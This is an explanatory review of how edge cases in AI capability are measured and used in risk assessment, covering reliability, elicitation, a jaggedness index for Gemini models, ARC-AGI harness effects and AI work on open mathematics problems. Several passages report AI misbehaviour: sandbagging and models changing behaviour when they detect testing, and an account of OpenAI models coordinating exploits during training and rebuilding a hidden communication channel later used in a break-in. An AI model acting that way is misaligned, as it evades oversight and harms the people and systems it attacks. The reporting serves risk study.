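# Edge Cases of Generative AI Capability and Their Use in Risk Assessment

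## What edge cases of AI capability are

A generative AI model responds to requests with text, code or images, or with actions when it is connected to other software. Evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and usually report the share of tasks a model completed. This average describes everyday use fairly well but is a poor guide to edge cases of capability, which are borderline results such as a task the model completes one time in ten, a harmful answer it gives once in a million requests, or a dangerous skill it may or may not have. Developers and regulators often have to use these results to decide whether a model can go on sale and with what safeguards.

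The term "edge case" comes from software engineering, where it means an input at the extreme of its range. Ministry of Testing's glossary entry *Edge case* gives the example of someone pasting a 10,000-character essay into a name field meant for 50 characters. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) uses the example of a registration form that accepts login names of 6 to 15 characters. Testing lengths 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16 is enough, because programmers make most of their mistakes at the limits, for instance by typing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to". Lengths 5 and 6 expose eight of the ten wrong comparisons that a programmer could write for the lower limit.

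This works because somebody specified the boundary in advance, every length between 6 and 15 should be treated the same way, and an ordinary program does the same thing each time it runs. But nobody specified which mathematics problems a language model should solve. The model may also solve one problem and fail a very similar one, and its result can change when the same request is repeated.

AI evaluation has no standard definition of "edge case". Even in automated driving, where engineers have used the term for years, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reports that a unified definition is hard to find. It notes that some researchers reserve "edge case" for one parameter at its limit and "corner case" for an unusual combination of normal parameter values, while others count anything new on the road as an edge case, such as the first e-scooters, however common it later becomes.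 *Autorubric* (2026) uses the term for deliberately ambiguous samples that test automated graders. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) uses an explicitly broad definition for program analysis that includes exact thresholds, sensor failures and counterintuitive outcomes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the edge as where values conflict, where the people affected disagree, or where the model lacks the information to answer responsibly.

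From here on, "edge case" means a task, output or model whose result is so close to a boundary that an average score does not show which side it is on.

### Three boundaries

One boundary of AI capability lies between tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot. Near this boundary, a model may complete a task on some attempts and fail on others, much as an amateur pianist may get through a difficult piece on some evenings and break down on others. The model's ability is then better described by how often it succeeds than by a yes or no. Tasks that the strongest current models complete only sometimes, or have only just begun to complete, are called frontier tasks.

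Another boundary separates outputs that never occur from outputs that sometimes do. A vending machine may drop two cans instead of one once in several thousand sales. An owner who tests it fifty times will probably not see this and may conclude that it never happens, but some customers will get two cans. Similarly, a model may answer a few thousand test questions harmlessly and still produce harmful outputs once millions of people use it.

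The remaining boundary is the capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance by developers or lawmakers, at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards. Measurements are sometimes too coarse to show whether a model is over the threshold, just as a scale accurate to within 0.2 tonnes cannot show whether a lorry that reads 9.9 tonnes is over a bridge's ten-tonne limit. In such cases, a developer may treat the model as over, a practice known as precautionary designation.

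Boundaries also move. The first time any model completes a particular task is a boundary development, regardless of how average scores change.

### Capability, reliability, propensity and risk

Discussions of borderline models go wrong most easily where they run four different properties together. Capability is what a model can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat it as a hidden quantity that one infers from successes and failures on tasks of known difficulty, and they take the standard formula from item response theory, the statistics of educational testing:

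P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. With a steepness of 1, a model whose ability is one unit below the difficulty succeeds about 27% of the time, and a model three units below succeeds about 5% of the time. On this account, the probability of success rises gradually as ability increases relative to difficulty, and an edge case is a task in the range between reliable failure and reliable success.

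A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, and more of it is not always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, and a model that is too cautious or too reckless will miss it. Their formula therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band of suitable values in the middle. They prompted models from six families to show more or less of four tendencies, including risk aversion. Propensity estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the fitting, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies through prompts and used mostly easy questions, the results are weaker evidence about tendencies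 that arise in training. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability as, roughly, the dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into four parts: whether a model behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can predict its own failures, and how bad those failures are. In the paper's tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, accuracy improved much more than reliability over two years of releases.

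Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and it depends on much besides the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses uranium enrichment as an example. A model may explain enrichment well, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material. A skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a barrier that was keeping a particular actor from causing a particular harm. The same answer can be useless to a novice but quite useful to a state with a civilian nuclear programme.

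Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a hard piece of software in two attempts out of ten. Its capability is high but its reliability is low, so it would not suit a company that wanted a dependable nightly check. If it also refuses nearly every request to attack other people's systems, its propensity for that harm is low. The risk may still be considerable, because an attacker who gets around the refusals can run the model repeatedly and needs only one success. By contrast, an assistant that sorts invoices without error but can do nothing else is highly reliable, has modest capability and poses little risk.

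### What an average leaves out

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Model A solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and model B solves half of each, so both score 50%.

A is the better tool for someone with easy work to hand over. For someone worried about a dangerous ability at the level of the hard tasks, A gives little cause for concern on this evidence and B gives a lot. The average also doesn't show whether B solves the same 25 hard tasks every time or has an even chance on each. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the model has an even chance. Model A therefore scores 1 on consistency, and B scores anything from 0 to 1 depending on how consistently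 it succeeds or fails on each task.

If models resembled people, one could guess the pattern from the total, since a person who solves hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones. Models often don't follow that rule. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) calls their profiles "jagged" and concludes that human intuitions about where a model will struggle are unreliable. (One group of researchers has turned jaggedness into an index.)

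Averaging is most misleading when failures differ in severity, because a formatting slip and a deleted database both count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a model that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look excellent. Bao and colleagues add that ordinary scoring can rank models in the wrong order. A model that asks whether a user has authority to run a security test may rate as less helpful than one that simply complies. They wrote 91 prompts of this kind, tested four models on them, and judged that only 13.7% of the replies handled the conflict or uncertainty properly. The prompts are synthetic and the sample is small, and Bao and colleagues claim only that the gap exists.

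### Elicitation and lower bounds

A test result depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the evaluator's use of prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training to bring out what the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully), and evaluators observe only performance.

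A model's test score can rise sharply with a better harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and lets it work over repeated turns. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. The model exploited 5% of them in the original test. When Google's Project Naptime gave it a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

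Nobody had changed the model. The 5% and the 71% were both lower bounds on what it could do. A success shows that a model can do a task under test conditions, provided the answer had not leaked into its training data and the scoring was sound. How well the skill carries over to messier work outside the test remains uncertain.

A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, lacked a tool, received a poorly written prompt, or had too few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a large international review, some models can now tell a test from real use and change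 their behaviour accordingly.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's ability. That seems right if the standard is strict proof, but it is too sweeping for practical decisions about misuse. As they partly concede, those decisions depend on what an attacker could get the model to do, not on every ability latent in it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's guide to current practice, advises testers to match the effort of realistic adversaries, to use versions of the model with fewer refusals, and to leave a margin because techniques improve after release. Failure after that much effort is real evidence that the model lacks an ability, unlike failure after one plain prompt, which shows very little.

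Much of the published literature uses set-ups closer to the plain prompt. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The size of the lag is uncertain because few papers state when they ran their tests, and among those that do, the median lag is about a third as large. The audit also did not rerun any tests, so some of the reported failures may well persist in newer models. Still, when an abstract claims that AI cannot do a task, the evidence is often that one older model failed at it in one minimal set-up.

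### Why study edge cases, and why not

The argument for using edge cases in risk assessment is largely that they give people more time to prepare. Usually, a model can complete a task occasionally before any model can do so routinely. In between, developers can build safeguards, software firms can fix weaknesses and governments can write rules. All of this takes time, so a society that waits for average performance to improve will start late. CSIS notes that the United States government's revised framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

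Edge cases matter more when a model is widely used and the possible harm is severe. A model that handles a hundred million requests a day will give a one-in-a-million answer about a hundred times a day. That doesn't matter if the answer is trivial, but if even one instance could help cause mass casualties, the average quality of the other answers is irrelevant. Aviation regulators reason in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues report that these regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For AI testing, the Frontier Model Forum concludes that missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

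It is unclear how much warning edge cases give. Barnett and Thiergart point out that relying on them requires milder "precursor" abilities to appear well before the dangerous ones, which nothing guarantees. Both could appear at the same time, or between two scheduled tests. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. According to CSIS's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models had already coordinated exploits over shared infrastructure weeks earlier, during training. OpenAI patched the immediate holes and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

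Critics can object that edge cases are anecdotes selected for being unusual. When someone publishes a spectacular success and leaves out the many failures, readers get a picture of AI that no ordinary user would recognise. Pan and colleagues make it a rule to use incident stories to classify causes but not to compute rates, because nobody recorded how many uses went without incident. Repeated false alarms also teach officials and the public to discount the next one, and an impressive demonstration can push regulators towards restrictions that are unnecessary given the actual barriers to harm.

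Testing for dangerous abilities also takes specialists' time away from everyday failures, such as an airline's chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, or a consultancy's report to the Australian government with references that did not exist. The Frontier Model Forum describes the most realistic of these tests as extremely resource-intensive, and specialists can spend months on a hypothetical weapon. Small but certain harms to millions of people may well outweigh a large harm that never happens. Rabanser and colleagues note that when Anthropic surveyed more than 80,000 people, the most common worry was unreliability.

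A weakness of that last argument is that its examples are also incident stories without denominators. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give an improbable disaster, which is a question of values. But much of it is about facts that vary from case to case: whether the evaluators counted every attempt, how long after the first success routine use began, and whether anyone did anything useful in the meantime.

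## Measuring uneven ability in two Gemini models

The idea that AI ability is jagged comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which gave 758 of its consultants tasks modelled on their daily work. Each consultant was randomly assigned to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which they first released in September 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026.

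About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders scored their answers 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the consultants without AI. The weaker consultants gained the most from having GPT-4.

The other half advised a company on which of its brands could grow most. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the accompanying interview notes pointed to a different answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive,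 even when they were wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the limit of GPT-4's usefulness a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on either side of it. They tested only one task beyond the frontier, and its designers had revised it until they were confident that GPT-4 would struggle with it. The experiment shows that skilled people will accept a model's errors, but not how much of their work lies beyond the frontier. It also measured people working with a model, but a risk assessor often needs to know about the model itself.

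### A profile and an index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure a model's jaggedness. They use two of Google's own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, as examples.

The baseline is human performance. Hardly anyone is equally good at arithmetic, drawing and persuasion, so the comparison is with a group of people rather than one person. A model counts as smooth if the same tasks are easy or hard for it as for people, and as jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from theirs.

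The evaluator first chooses a list of abilities. It might contain the ten to twenty broad abilities that psychologists distinguish, such as memory and reasoning, or practical skills such as coding, or the jobs for which people actually use AI. For each item, the evaluator takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ, and divides by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores are spread:

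z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person, and a z-score of −1 that it is one below. Some models are so far ahead of people on some tasks that a single score would swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C, for which they suggest 3. Anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. The row of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of those scores:

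J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄′ is the average clipped score. J is 0 if the model's score relative to people is the same on every task, and with a limit of 3 it cannot exceed 3.

The worked example has two tasks. One is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question competition for strong high-school students. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few before-and-after pairs, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

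| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score of 1.99 would place it in roughly the top 3% of the competition's human field, and its puzzle score of −1.02 would place it in roughly the bottom 16% of people. The scores average 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the scores. That distance is 1.81 for Gemini 3 Pro, so its J is 0.91.

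### Problems with the index

J fell by 0.60 from one model to the next, which Morris and colleagues describe as Gemini's abilities becoming smoother. But Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor on both tasks. Its z-score rose by 0.30 in mathematics and by 1.49 on the puzzles, and J fell because the lower score rose more. A falling J therefore does not show that the newer model is weaker or safer. J would be 0 whether a model was three standard deviations above people at everything or three below them at everything.

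The index also doesn't show which abilities are high and which are low. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1.99 on the puzzles and −1.02 in mathematics, its J would still be 1.50. This matters for risk assessment because a model that is excellent at finding software flaws and poor at writing verse may need safeguards that a model with the opposite strengths does not.

Clipping causes a more serious problem. Morris and colleagues hope that large changes in J could serve as an early warning. But suppose one model is 4 standard deviations above human experts at breaking into computer systems, and its successor is 12 above. Both scores are clipped to 3, so if nothing else changed, J would be the same for both models, although the second might be far more dangerous. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human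 performance, though this would still hide differences above the limit. Another option they suggest is a measure of spread based on medians, which extreme values affect less.

The clip has no effect in the Gemini example because even a perfect score on either test gives a z-score below the clipping limit. A perfect AIME score of 15 gives a z-score of 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would have a J of 0.47, and all of that unevenness would come from the tests and the spread of human scores on them.

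The two human groups also differ. Students qualify for the AIME by doing well in an earlier competition, and Morris and colleagues describe this baseline as an expert one. The puzzle scores come from a more general group. Measured against ordinary adults, both models would probably be at or near the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The direction of the change would be the same, but the sizes depend heavily on the comparison group.

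Adding more tasks would make the index more representative, but it could also hide a single peak. Suppose a model matches the average person on nineteen of twenty abilities and reaches the limit of 3 on the other. Its J would be 0.65, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, even though that one peak might be the only worrying thing about the model.

Morris and colleagues present the two tasks only as an illustration and leave measurements of real models to later research. They say that the index J loses detail that the profile keeps, and they recommend also tracking a model's "floor", its general level of ability across tasks. They consider a rising floor a warning because a complicated attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, and because dangerous peaks are more likely to develop in a model that is competent across the board.

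This answers part of the criticism. The profile shows which scores are high, which distinguishes a model from one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and the floor shows when everything has improved. Clipping remains a problem because the profile consists of the same clipped scores. An evaluator assessing danger would also need to publish the unclipped scores, at least for the abilities that could do serious harm. J is then useful for the narrower purpose of tracking successive versions of a model on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed human baseline.

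It is also unclear whether a model with a low J is safer. Morris and colleagues propose two opposing hypotheses. The first is that jagged models are more dangerous, because a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense may pursue its instructions without foreseeing the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem". The second is that jagged models are safer, because they need people to fill the large gaps in their abilities and are less able to carry out a long plan by themselves.

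Both hypotheses could be true, since the first is mainly about accidents and misuse and the second about a model escaping human control. The gaps probably offer the least protection against misuse. If a model can write an exploit but can't plan a campaign, a criminal who is good at planning can do the planning. No experiment has tested either hypothesis, and J could not be used to decide between them without information about which abilities are missing.

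### How fast low points fill

Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak point was visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-1, on which language models had scored poorly for years. Training larger models on more text helped little, because each puzzle was new and a model could not solve it by recalling similar ones. Scores began to rise when developers taught models to work through a problem at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, already above the human average. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5%, according to ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests. On Morris and colleagues' scale, scores rose from −1.02 to 1.46 over a few generations of models. Reasoning models also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

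ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the release scored about 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, about four times the previous record, according to The Decoder. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model.

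The same report also gives Astra a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize had run the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's earlier reasoning stays available from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long. A capable model may still fail in the Standard harness because its notes leave out something important.

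| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made a much larger difference than the reasoning effort. Astra did better at the lowest reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter than at the highest without it. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

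Astra was one case among several. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing the record tripled the score of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July entry that scored 100% on the public demonstration games, at a cost of about $3,000. That result is weaker evidence, because developers can study the public games in advance and ARC Prize leaves the community to check the entries.

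Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing models, because all of them were tested under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under those conditions. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The 99.9% score is closer to what a user could get Astra to do on these games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers, but TNW notes that it relies on documented features that any developer can turn on when using OpenAI's models.

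The gap also makes jaggedness harder to measure. Morris and colleagues measure models without tools, and suggest that evaluators could also measure whole systems, including their tools and interfaces. In September 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was still a relative weakness for Astra when the model was tested in its plainest set-up, but the weakness disappeared when the whole system was tested. Much of the apparent weakness in solving unfamiliar games was therefore difficulty keeping track of what had already happened, which ordinary software could make up for.

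Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to establish how many moves people need. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure. It still declines to call Astra an artificial general intelligence (a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person) because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real work doesn't.

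### What the strongest models still get wrong

Reading a clock is probably the best-known ordinary task at which advanced models fail. VentureBeat's account of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, describes a test with 180 clock designs. Google's Gemini Deep Think read the time correctly in 50.1% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 50.6%, compared with about 90% for people. Extra training on 5,000 artificial images helped only with familiar clock faces, not with distorted dials or thinner hands. The strongest models are now well ahead of these and may do better.

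Models have also done poorly at customer service. In the same survey, no model completed more than 71% of the tasks in τ-bench, where a model has to talk to a customer, use a company's software and follow its rules. There is some newer evidence that this weakness has lasted. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on support tasks for a bank. It also did worse at reasoning over long documents and at scientific programming in Python.

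Astra also still makes things up. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, its hallucination rate (how often a model gives a false answer when it should admit that it doesn't know) was 51%. That is much better than the previous model's 92%, but still poor by the standards of a careful person. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% on its own test. Two Stanford researchers searched OpenAI's documentation for an explanation of that test and found barely any details, not even the number of questions, so there is no good way to reconcile the two figures.

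Evidence on the models released in November 2026 is more impressionistic. In *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, Zvi judged that models were still remarkably bad at writing. The same issue covered a run of major mathematical proofs. A week later, in *AI #197*, he called GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and said he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. These are one heavy user's opinions, and others may find the same model more useful for their own work.

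Training may explain some of this pattern. Developers can improve a model quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as proofs and finished games, and Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more jagged. A computer can't check the quality of prose in the same way. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can easily check whether a model has read a clock correctly.

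## Mathematical problems no one had solved

Computers can check answers in mathematics more easily than in almost any other field, and models have improved at mathematics very quickly. By September 2026, the best models could solve almost all the hard test questions with known answers. Researchers have therefore started testing models on problems that no one has solved, where answers are harder to mark.

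### FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Nearly all the problems are unpublished, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The hardest group of problems is called Tier 4.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the top score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, eight different problems (17%) across the two. Evaluators call the 17% figure pass@2, because it estimates the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. In September 2026, QbitAI reported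 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved.

The 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets of questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. A month later it released a new version, which according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrections and 7 removals, which left 43 problems in that tier. Two of those are public, and 97.6% would be 40 of the other 41.

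A model that answers a faulty question correctly can be marked wrong, so the old scores were probably too low. The only estimate is from a vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier, a gain of about ten points. But errors in the questions cannot explain most of the rise since 2025. Even if o4-mini solved three problems in July 2025 and would also have solved all 12 of the corrected ones, its score would have been only 15 out of 41, or 37%.

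OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the 28 than on the 20. GPT-5 Pro did worse, solving three of the 28 (11%) but five of the 20 (25%). Astra missed at most one problem in the whole corrected set, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems in it.

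### Sixty-eight open problems

An open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. AI companies announced solutions to several in 2026, but an announcement does not give a success rate. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The mathematician Terence Tao had made a similar complaint about AI results in general at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians.

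For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed a list of problems before any model attempted them so that they could calculate a success rate. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 were still open in the catalogue that Bloom maintains. Some of these are obscure and turn out to be easy, so Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting enough for a human solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

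A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. It works without human help or internet access, but it has a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each problem, and the attempt ends after 72 hours or $300 of computation.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five:

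| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The goal is to make the largest number in a set of n such numbers as small as possible. If each number is double the one before, the largest is half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this share could not fall below some fixed level above zero. Astra's counterexample shows that it can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

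Astra solved two of the 68 problems (2.9%) with one attempt at each and at most $300 per problem. This is an estimate of how often it solves problems of this kind under those limits, and it is the right figure for comparing models because all five models worked under the same conditions. The whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. With more money and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 (7.4%), which is a lower bound on the share of these problems it can solve that way. That effort cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The other four models did not get the extra attempts, so nobody knows how many they would have solved.

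With so few successes, a small change in the budget can alter the score considerably. Astra also disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but at a cost of $405. Epoch AI had calculated Astra's spending using an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones, and accidentally let Astra run past the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the solution. If the limit had been $405, Astra would have scored 4.4%.

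The failures also do not show that the other 63 problems are beyond Astra. It made 172 attempts at 56 of them, about three each, which is too few to rule out an occasional success. It may also have found correct arguments that it could not express in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another well-known Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to derive an advanced result that the original proof could cite.

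By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had released many of those solutions earlier that month as part of a large batch of proofs.

### How mathematicians check a proof

Traditionally, an expert checks a proof by reading it. A good reader notices gaps and can judge whether the result is new and important, and whether the proof credits earlier work. But this is slow, and readers can miss errors or disagree. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, needed 30 referees to assess 39 AI-written solutions in its second round. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that referees have to repeat this work for every new system.

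Journals add an editor and a formal decision but depend on the same kind of reading. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014.

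In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, however long the proof is. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem that mathematicians care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends asking of any Lean proof whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

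Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean that the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running compiled code. For one text-handling function, the definition returned an empty piece of text, while the compiled code returned a full one. A proof that used both methods could conclude that the two pieces of text were equal, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

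The kernel was sound. The fake proof relied on the extra assumption that the compiler was correct. A standard Lean command lists all the assumptions behind a proof, and Epoch AI's benchmark automatically rejects any proof with assumptions beyond Lean's usual three. But someone who sees only the tick marks on the screen can't tell the fake from a real proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and Navier–Stokes

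On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

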